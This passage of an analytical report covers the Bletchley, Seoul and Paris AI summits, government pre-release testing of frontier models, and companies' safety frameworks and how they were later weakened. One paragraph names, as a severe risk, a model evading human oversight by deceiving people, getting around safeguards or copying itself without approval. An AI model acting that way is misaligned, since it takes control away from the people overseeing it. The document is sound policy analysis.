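Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. The campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group had coordinated it with the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) gives the main complaint, that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI while a few corporations tried to shape the rules. UNI Global Union, an international union federation, reproduced a passage in which the signatories called the summit a closed-door event that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. The TUC's Kate Bell pointed out that AI was already helping to decide who gets hired and fired.

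Mian told MPs that press reports had "massively oversold" the split between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential risk. He said the government had published the list of civil society organisations that came, and they did not all belong to one camp. Clifford rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks altogether. He said one roundtable had opened with research on bias by the government's own testers, who had shown that a chatbot gave less ambitious advice when the wording of a question suggested that the person asking was working class. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that on the second day some ministers also raised deepfakes and disinformation in coming elections.

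The organisers defended the agenda more convincingly than the guest list. They invited the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work on harms that AI causes today, but the published list contains no trade union and none of the three organisations that coordinated the letter. The discussion of present harms also led to fewer decisions than the discussion of frontier risks. The ministers who discussed elections agreed that the problem needed rapid collaboration but set up nothing to provide it. The largest sum announced for wider concerns was £80 million for responsible AI in Africa, from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others.

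Greg Clark, who chaired the MPs' committee, pressed the point by citing a draft American memorandum that would require federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and report on their use of AI in areas such as policing, asylum decisions and tenant screening. In Britain, public bodies could choose whether to record how they used algorithms, and Clark said they had filed only six such records in more than a year. Mian answered that existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner, already had the powers they needed. Clark was criticising British domestic policy more than the summit, but his figures partly supported the letter's signatories.

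### The testing agreement

The promise that got the most attention came from a smaller meeting that Sunak chaired on 2 November. The participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the EU, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they "recognised the importance" of working together to test next-generation models for risks to national security, safety and society.

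The commitments in that statement are loose. Governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own ability to test models. They planned to share results with other countries where the developer would release the model, if they could do so safely, and to work towards common standards "in due course". The statement does not specify how long before release a government should receive a model, what kind of access it should have, or what should happen if the model does badly in tests.

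Ministers and officials described the deal in firmer terms. Sunak announced that governments and companies would test new models "before they are released". The UK government wrote in the chair's summary that participants had agreed to "state-led testing" before release. Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on such testing for the most extreme risks. When an MP asked how firm the agreement was, he conceded that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

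The texts also differ on which government does the testing. The joint statement makes each government responsible for ensuring that models developed in its own country are evaluated by someone outside the company. In the chair's summary, Britain welcomed companies' commitments to let its new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. An American company that gave early access only to American officials could therefore claim to have honoured the joint statement, while Britain could say the company had broken its commitment.

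Clifford gave MPs two reasons for involving governments. Companies lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed to test for them properly, and they face growing commercial pressure. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor in chatbots, but Clifford expected it to be under great pressure to release its next model sooner.

Company leaders welcomed the testing plan in general terms. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that governments' ability to measure AI models was critical to managing the risks, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that robust safety tests would take a collective effort. In their published remarks, neither man promised access to a particular model. Raimondo said that the British and American institutes would work "in lockstep".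 Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued in *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* that nobody could test complex algorithms exhaustively, so developers also had to act quickly when problems appeared. Britain's institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Clifford said the institute was not asking for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it could test for the risks in question by using a model in the form the public would get.

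### China's place on the second day

China did not join the testing agreement, and Wu's ministry declined to explain why. Early reports said Wu had missed the entire second day, but the ministry later said he had attended a ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. He did not appear in the official photograph.

Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there had been no disagreement and that the organisers had always planned two meetings that day. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired one for all the countries, where Wu took part and supported the scientific report. Sunak chaired the other, for "like-minded" governments only. Clifford was defending an event he had helped to run, but the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said much the same on television the day before the meeting, so the exclusion appears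 to have been planned.

Clifford's reason was that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so each side could test its own companies' models. He also pointed out that intrusive security testing requires more trust than Britain and China had. The argument about customers holds for a chatbot that a company runs on its own computers, but not for open-weight models, which people in any country can download.

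### Whether governments got access

The British institute's first published results, in May 2024, came from models that were already public. It had tested them that April for cyber, chemical and biological risks, for the strength of their safeguards and for their ability to act autonomously, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*. (The institute changed its name in February 2025.)

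On 28 May 2024 the committee of MPs that had questioned Clifford reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the MPs considered this a breach of the Bletchley agreement and wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* more cautiously describes the MPs as concerned about "suggestions" of such refusals. Some companies did cooperate. The AI Security Institute said, before it changed its name, that it had carried out several tests before release. Access in the first year probably depended on the company.

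In August 2024 the American institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These made the promise firmer than the Bletchley statement had, because each company now had an agreement with a named agency.

In January 2025 the British government agreed with a committee of MPs that AI needed its own legislation, and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models (SCL (2025), *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). Testing was still voluntary that October, when the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models, some before release and some after (Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that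 Britain preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use, and that the institute's role was to gather evidence for government decisions (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, its parent standards agency. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of unreleased models.

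In one way this goes further than what Britain asked for in 2023, because developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do when nothing makes them refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. But the American and British totals do not show how many models governments examined before release, or how many reached the public without any government test.

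The agreements also do less for other countries than the Bletchley plan would have. Under that plan, governments intended to share results with countries where a model would be available. NIST describes evaluators from across the American government and an interest in how the United States compares with its competitors, but mentions no foreign partners. Amazon, Inflection, Meta and Mistral also took part in the Bletchley agreement, but NIST does not name them in its announcement.

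## Seoul, May 2024, and the companies' safety commitments

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired an online session for leaders on the first day, and ministers met on the second. Leaders endorsed one text, ministers endorsed another, and companies signed a third. Compliance with the companies' text is the easiest to check, because each company had to publish a document by a deadline.

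### Who endorsed what, and where China stood

The leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published the same day. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the declaration, which sets no deadlines, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", supported the creation of AI safety institutes and annexed a statement of intent to link the institutes.

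China is not on that list. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, says China refrained from signing, which may make its absence sound more deliberate than it was. The same ten countries and the EU had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley, in the meeting that Sunak limited to "like-minded" governments. The hosts may have just invited the same group again.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer statement on 22 May. The 27 were the ten countries from the leaders' session and 17 others, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China did not sign. Its absence is more telling here because Chinese officials took part in person in that day's safety discussions in Seoul, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In that announcement, the government gave no reason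 for China's absence from the signatories and said it looked forward to "continued engagement".

The third text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had 16 signatories on the first day, all listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. Zhipu signed this text, which had the most specific promises of the three, although China's government endorsed neither of the governments' texts.

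Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the companies' commitments. The text's eight numbered paragraphs describe a procedure that each company would design for itself and then follow.

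As a first step, a company undertakes to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It should also consider results from outside evaluators and its home government, but again only "as appropriate".

Next, the company sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it. It can define them by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by how people will use the model. It must explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. Under a drafting standard that became important later, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold.

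The company then explains which measures will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no measures can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest commitment in any of the three texts, but the company itself decides whether the remaining risk is low enough, and nobody else can overrule it.

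The other paragraphs concern accountability. Companies promise to assign roles and resources for meeting the commitments, to be open about how they carry them out, and to explain what part outsiders play. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

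All 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the summit in France to show how they had done these things. Each framework would be a company policy focused on severe risks and containing the thresholds and the procedure.

Two clauses make it harder to judge whether a company kept its commitments. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a company with weaker models could argue that it had no frontier risks to manage, although the promise to publish a framework contains no such exception. Companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, if they announced the change and gave reasons.

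### Anthropic's policy as an example

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025, since updated with events from 2026) describes it as the first document of its kind, developed with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The policy is a useful example because it covers most of the Seoul steps and Anthropic has had to apply it.

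The policy sets thresholds for two dangerous capabilities: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and carrying out AI research and development autonomously. If a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic has to move it to a higher AI Safety Level, a numbered tier of protections. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of rule an "if-then commitment".

In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to launch Claude Opus 4 and could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, so it applied the third level of protection as a precaution. It tightened security around the model weights and made the model harder to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards. The Seoul text does not specify what companies must do when their tests are inconclusive, so Anthropic was stricter than its promise required.

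Anthropic also committed to notifying a US government body about any model that needs more than the second level of security, which fits the Seoul provision on sharing information with home governments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic was the only one of twelve companies to describe in detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk.

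METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. That promise was the part of the policy closest to the strongest sentence in the Seoul text.

### How many companies published a framework

The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. METR's list of published policies, dated 8 February, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All eight were among the 16 original signatories, so at least half had published a policy by about the deadline. METR gave these names as examples, so the full number may have been higher.

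The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog group, was less generous. It graded each of the 16 companies by comparing its policies with the components of the Seoul promise. On 19 February it announced that ten had failed to fulfil every component publicly. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The grades are the group's own judgement of how good the policies were, so a different assessor could easily have given a company a higher or lower grade.

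The two results are compatible because they use different standards. METR lists companies that have published a framework for severe risks, whereas the Midas Project checked whether the framework contained everything the company had promised. Meta and xAI met the first standard but not the second, so they appear on METR's list and among the Midas Project's ten failures. At least eight of the 16 companies kept the promise on time by METR's standard, but only six did by the Midas Project's.

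By December 2025, METR had counted twelve frameworks among the 20 signatories. The table follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and sorts the companies by when they signed.

| Status in December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
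| Published only a related document | IBM, Samsung | – |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not accept either as a framework for severe risks. If METR is right, six of the original 16 companies were ten months late. The four companies that joined in February 2025 had only three days before the deadline, so it is fairer to judge them by what they did afterwards. Two of them had published frameworks by the end of the year.

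Some of the silent companies had welcomed the commitments in the British government's announcement. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection, said there that "we look forward to discussing our safety framework" at the French summit. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, wrote of a "crucial responsibility" to ensure AI is safe.

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but neither had five of the other 17. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also made commitments at home, which the Carnegie Endowment found close in language to Seoul's. They promised to test for severe threats, disclose what models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety organisations. But a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

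The most recent check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute collected public documents and sent companies a questionnaire, and seven outside experts then graded nine developers on 37 indicators. One indicator is about the Seoul promise:

- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had signed and published.
- Mistral and Z.ai had signed but not published.
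- DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed.

The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, which could influence its grades, but whether a company has published a document is much less a matter of opinion. Its statements about whether companies follow their frameworks deserve more caution. For example, it relies on Anthropic's own answer to the questionnaire when it describes Anthropic's policy as substantially implemented.

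Trackers can also be wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published and partly in effect. This was probably an error, since METR's December count and the institute's 2026 edition both contradict it.

Z.ai's silence matters more now than it did in 2024. CAISI (2026) judged the company's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, so Z.ai can't easily argue that the commitments are meant for other companies. Mistral's case is less clear because it has signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral could satisfy the EU with an unpublished framework, but that would not fulfil the promise it made at Seoul.

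### What companies did with the promise after publishing

Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise to check. The rest covers what a framework contains and how a company changes it, and even the twelve companies that published have a weaker record on those points.

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and are stricter than anything the companies signed, so the scores do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments. They also measure what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

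But some of the findings do bear on the Seoul text, in which companies had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often defined tolerable risk with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. An outsider reading such a framework cannot tell what the company will do, or check afterwards whether it did what it promised.

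The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clearly explaining why. The Seoul text allows changes, but companies agreed to give their reasons in public. A company that weakens its framework without explaining why therefore breaks its commitment, even if the new version is defensible.

Some companies attached conditions from the start. In its framework, published shortly before the Paris summit, Meta promised security against theft as far as was "commercially practicable". Google said in its framework from the same period that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for commercial cost or for what rivals do.

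By mid-2026 this kind of condition had become common. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and that some now tied the decision to their competitors' behaviour. Anthropic cited collective action problems for its February 2026 change, meaning that one company's restraint achieves little if the others carry on. METR's policy director called the change further evidence that society is unprepared for AI's potential catastrophic risks. The director also worried that without yes-or-no thresholds, danger could build gradually and nobody would react.

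Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise depends on how one reads the clause that allows companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to evolve. The promise not to build a model whose risks cannot be controlled is in paragraph IV, so a company that drops it and publishes its reasons can say it is following the text. The objection is that this reading makes the strongest promise in the text meaningless, since a company could withdraw it as soon as keeping it became a burden. In May 2024, the British government presented the promise as something companies "have committed to", without mentioning that they could revise it.

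Anthropic seems to have kept the letter of the promise but not its spirit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of current AI governance, identifies the underlying weakness, which is that the companies themselves design the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests, and can revise all of it without anyone else's agreement.

### The governments' promise to work on thresholds

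If each company sets its own threshold for severe risk, cautious companies fall behind reckless ones. Thresholds that governments had agreed on would reduce that problem. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without safeguards.

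The ministers named two capabilities that could pose such risks. One was meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human approval. The ministers did not include cyberattacks, although several companies have set thresholds for them.

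The ministers wrote that they had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They did not undertake to agree on anything, and could have kept their promise with a few discussion papers. People at the time described it as firmer than that. Donelan said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe", and Computer Weekly ran the headline *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

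The companies had agreed that their thresholds should align with any relevant international agreements their home governments had joined, so any threshold that governments had settled on ought to appear in the companies' frameworks. At the end of 2025, companies were still using their own systems. Anthropic had numbered safety levels. Amazon had "critical capability thresholds" for weapons proliferation, cyber operations and automated AI research. Microsoft sorted models into four levels from low to critical and required further review for the top two. Governments may have exchanged proposals that never reached the frameworks, but they had not given developers a common threshold to follow.

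There has been more agreement on which dangers deserve a threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares the American companies' thresholds with a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, and finds that both mainly address biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The paper treats this as a sign of an emerging global consensus. However, two governments can agree that biological weapons are a concern and still disagree about how much help a model may give before its developer has to stop.

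California's legislators have not filled this gap either. Under the state's law SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. But each company writes its own framework, so a developer with vague thresholds faces less legal risk than one with precise thresholds.

### How much Seoul changed

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, called the companies' commitments "a crucial and historic step forward" and expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought regulation would have to follow. The British government collected these comments for a press release, which was unlikely to include hostile ones.

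Zach Stein-Perlman, who had no part in the announcement, had a similar view. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, Stein-Perlman (2024) thought the promise was more real than almost any other kind companies could have made, short of all adopting one specific policy. But Stein-Perlman also thought hardly anyone paid attention to what such policies contained or whether companies followed them.

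The best argument for the Seoul promise is that outsiders could check whether companies kept it, because it had named signatories, a deadline and a public document. METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute could all say which companies had failed, which partly answers Stein-Perlman's reservation. The Bletchley testing agreement had no comparable means of checking, and its results were already in doubt by the time of the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of four major developers had yet to give the British institute the access they had agreed to.

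The counterargument is that the leading companies had already done most of what they promised. The 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted three developers with detailed public commitments of this kind: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Seoul text drew on their frameworks. OpenAI's Anna Makanju said in the British announcement that the commitments would promote practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". For these three companies, the summit turned an existing policy into an international promise. By mid-2026, all three had weakened or dropped the part about pausing.

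This argument is much less convincing for the companies just behind them. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were not among the three companies METR listed in 2024, but all five were on its list in February 2025. The Paris deadline explains this better than legal pressure does, because the EU's obligations for general-purpose models did not take effect until August 2025 and California's law came later still. Some of these companies may have been preparing for the EU's rules anyway, and it is impossible to know how many would have published frameworks without the Seoul commitments. But Meta published its framework only shortly before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

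The promise had the least effect on companies that did not want to publish. Six original signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty, and most of them had still produced nothing relevant by the end of 2025. Signing was voluntary, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. The British government had described the first 16 signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", but two of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute considered important enough to grade by 2026 were not among them.

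Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, predicted in May 2024 that the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. That has largely happened. The EU and California now call for safety frameworks from developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is nearly identical to California's law but has fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The Seoul commitments deserve only part of the credit, because legislators could have borrowed the idea directly from Anthropic's 2023 policy. But by the time legislators acted, a dozen companies had published frameworks, which made it harder for any developer to argue that writing one was impractical.

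## Paris, February 2025, and the refusal of the US and UK to sign

France and India chaired the third summit, which met at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, according to Laura Caroli in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025). US Vice President J. D. Vance led the American delegation, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke for China. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, in his place. Britain, which had started the series, and the United States refused to endorse the final statement.

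### From "safety" to "action"

Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that France agreed to host on the understanding that the meetings were about AI safety. By the time the summit opened, France had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and "action" mostly meant adopting AI and investing in it. In Caroli's account, Macron wanted to convey optimism, and the main subjects were innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* (2025) describes five work streams: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. None was only about severe risks, although the streams on trust and governance could cover such risks.

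France appears to have chosen this broader agenda before Donald Trump's election on 5 November 2024. The best evidence is a working group on AI governance that helped prepare the summit. Its chairs, one from India's technology ministry and one from the French foreign ministry, wrote that it had met for seven months (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*), so it must have started by about July 2024. The group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It took a "broad lens" that covered safety frameworks alongside technical standards, ethics guidelines and other policies.

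The new name also appears in *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), the report of a public consultation held for the summit. The report is dated 21 November, just over two weeks after the election, but the consultation had finished by then, so the election can't explain why France broadened the agenda. The election had more influence on the negotiations over the final text, because the Trump administration had been in office for only three weeks when the summit opened.

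The share of the programme that dealt with severe risks is hard to measure, because attendees mostly described where the discussions took place, not how long they lasted. One attendee, Ó hÉigeartaigh, had hoped in 2023 that Bletchley would lay a foundation. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), he wrote that participating organisations had hastily arranged presentations on new security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Discussion of the new International AI Safety Report happened in "a back room". Delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. He also found the discussion of current harms muted, so the time taken from severe risks did not go to the concerns of people who had complained about Bletchley's focus.

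Caroli's account is similar but milder. She counted around 100 side events over about ten days. The French government organised some of them, and some dealt specifically with frontier AI and loss of control, so people in Paris could discuss severe risks, though mostly not with the leaders. Companies that had published safety frameworks for the Paris deadline did not present those frameworks at the summit and promoted new products instead. Even the ITU's *AI Action Summit report*, which called the summit's approach to safety "more pragmatic", found the science report "somewhat out of kilter" with an event focused on "tools not rules".

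### What the statement contained

The text was nearly final before the summit began. On 7 February, EU delegates received the version for adoption, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which differed from the previous version only by a minor change to the title.

Governments set out six priorities in the final version, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in English:

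- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- using AI in ways that improve work and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet";
- coordinating international governance.

The practical steps were modest. Some of the governments launched a platform for public-interest AI. Governments also recognised a need to study AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories, and welcomed another observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency. They reaffirmed UN plans for a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

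The Paris statement covered the earlier summits in one sentence, which commended Bletchley and Seoul as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic texts, to note something is to acknowledge it without approving it or promising to follow it up. Leaders at Seoul had used the same verb for the companies' commitments on the day the companies made them. The deadline for publishing safety frameworks had arrived by the Paris summit, but governments neither asked which companies had met it nor set a new one.

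Ministers at Seoul had also hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, AI safety institutes or the science report. The only specific risks that governments promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. They praised past cooperation on AI safety but committed themselves to no further work on severe risks. Caroli wrote that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which is slightly too strong given that praise.

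The statement also does not commit governments to another summit in the series. Governments named four events for following up on their promises: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on ethics in Thailand, China's World AI Conference and the ITU's AI for Good summit. The French presidency announced separately that India would host the next summit, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025).

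### How many signed

The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), issued on 11 February, lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, counting the Vatican as one, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Canadian version lists the same names.

Press reports gave several other totals. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025) referred to 60 countries, which is right only if the two organisations count as countries. Caroli gave 61 countries and regional blocs, Climate Action gave 61 countries and two organisations, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories. Some governments may have signed late, since City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported Macron saying that countries could still sign after the summit. The safest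 figure for the day itself is 58 countries and two organisations.

Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, like the United States and Britain, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but were missing from the Paris list (Wildeford, *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, 2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh described several Bletchley countries as having refused to sign, but only the United States and Britain clearly did. A government can also be missing from a list because it sent nobody with authority to sign or had not finished its approval in time.

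### The American refusal

The United States did not immediately explain its decision, and Vance did not mention the statement in his fifteen-minute speech on 11 February. The speech is good evidence of the administration's AI policy but only indirect evidence of its objections to the text.

Near the beginning, Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the other leaders that his subject was the opportunity in AI and not its safety, which he treated as the theme of an earlier conference. He then made four points:

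- The United States would keep its lead in AI and wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- American AI must be free of ideological bias and must not become a tool for censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive and not replace them.

Vance aimed much of the speech at Europe. He complained about the EU's rules on online content and privacy, and said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also distrusted safety rules in general, because the companies asking for them were often already ahead in the market and the rules might protect them instead of the public. Kak had voiced a related suspicion at Bletchley, but she wanted more control over the large companies. Wildeford replied that large technology companies mostly lobby against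 regulation.

Vance's most quoted line was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, he added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window". He also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". So he accepted that AI could be dangerous, but he described a danger that came mainly from rival states, and he proposed to deny them the technology.

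Reports of what the Americans disliked in the statement come from unnamed sources. A newspaper report, reposted as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, cites an official from a signatory country who was present for the talks and said the United States disliked the language about multilateralism. Caroli says the United States also disliked references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit*, by the Brussels think tank EPC, gives the same three objections.

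If the Times was right, the United States got one of its three conditions, since the statement does not mention existential risk. But the statement has sustainability in its title and cites the UN General Assembly, UNESCO and the UN's Global Digital Compact. The text fits the reports that the United States objected to language on multilateralism and the environment better than the idea that it was rejecting AI safety, because the statement had so little about safety. PYMNTS reported that someone close to the organisers had expected the refusal because of American resistance to strict regulation, but that explanation also fits less well, because the statement would not have regulated anything.

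Before the summit, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing three sources, that no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute would travel to Paris. This was the clearest sign that the US government had lost interest in the technical side of safety. The administration made this choice separately from its decision not to sign the summit statement.

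### The British refusal

Downing Street said on 11 February that Britain did not sign because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with the "harder questions" about national security (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025)). Lord Vallance, a minister, gave the House of Lords the same reasons on 26 February, and Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated them in almost the same words in a letter to another peer on 24 July. The repetition shows that ministers kept to an agreed line, so the later answers add little to the first.

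Both complaints describe the text accurately. It does not mention national security. On governance, it lists the work of the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others, and calls for these efforts to be complementary, but it does not assign a task to any of these bodies.

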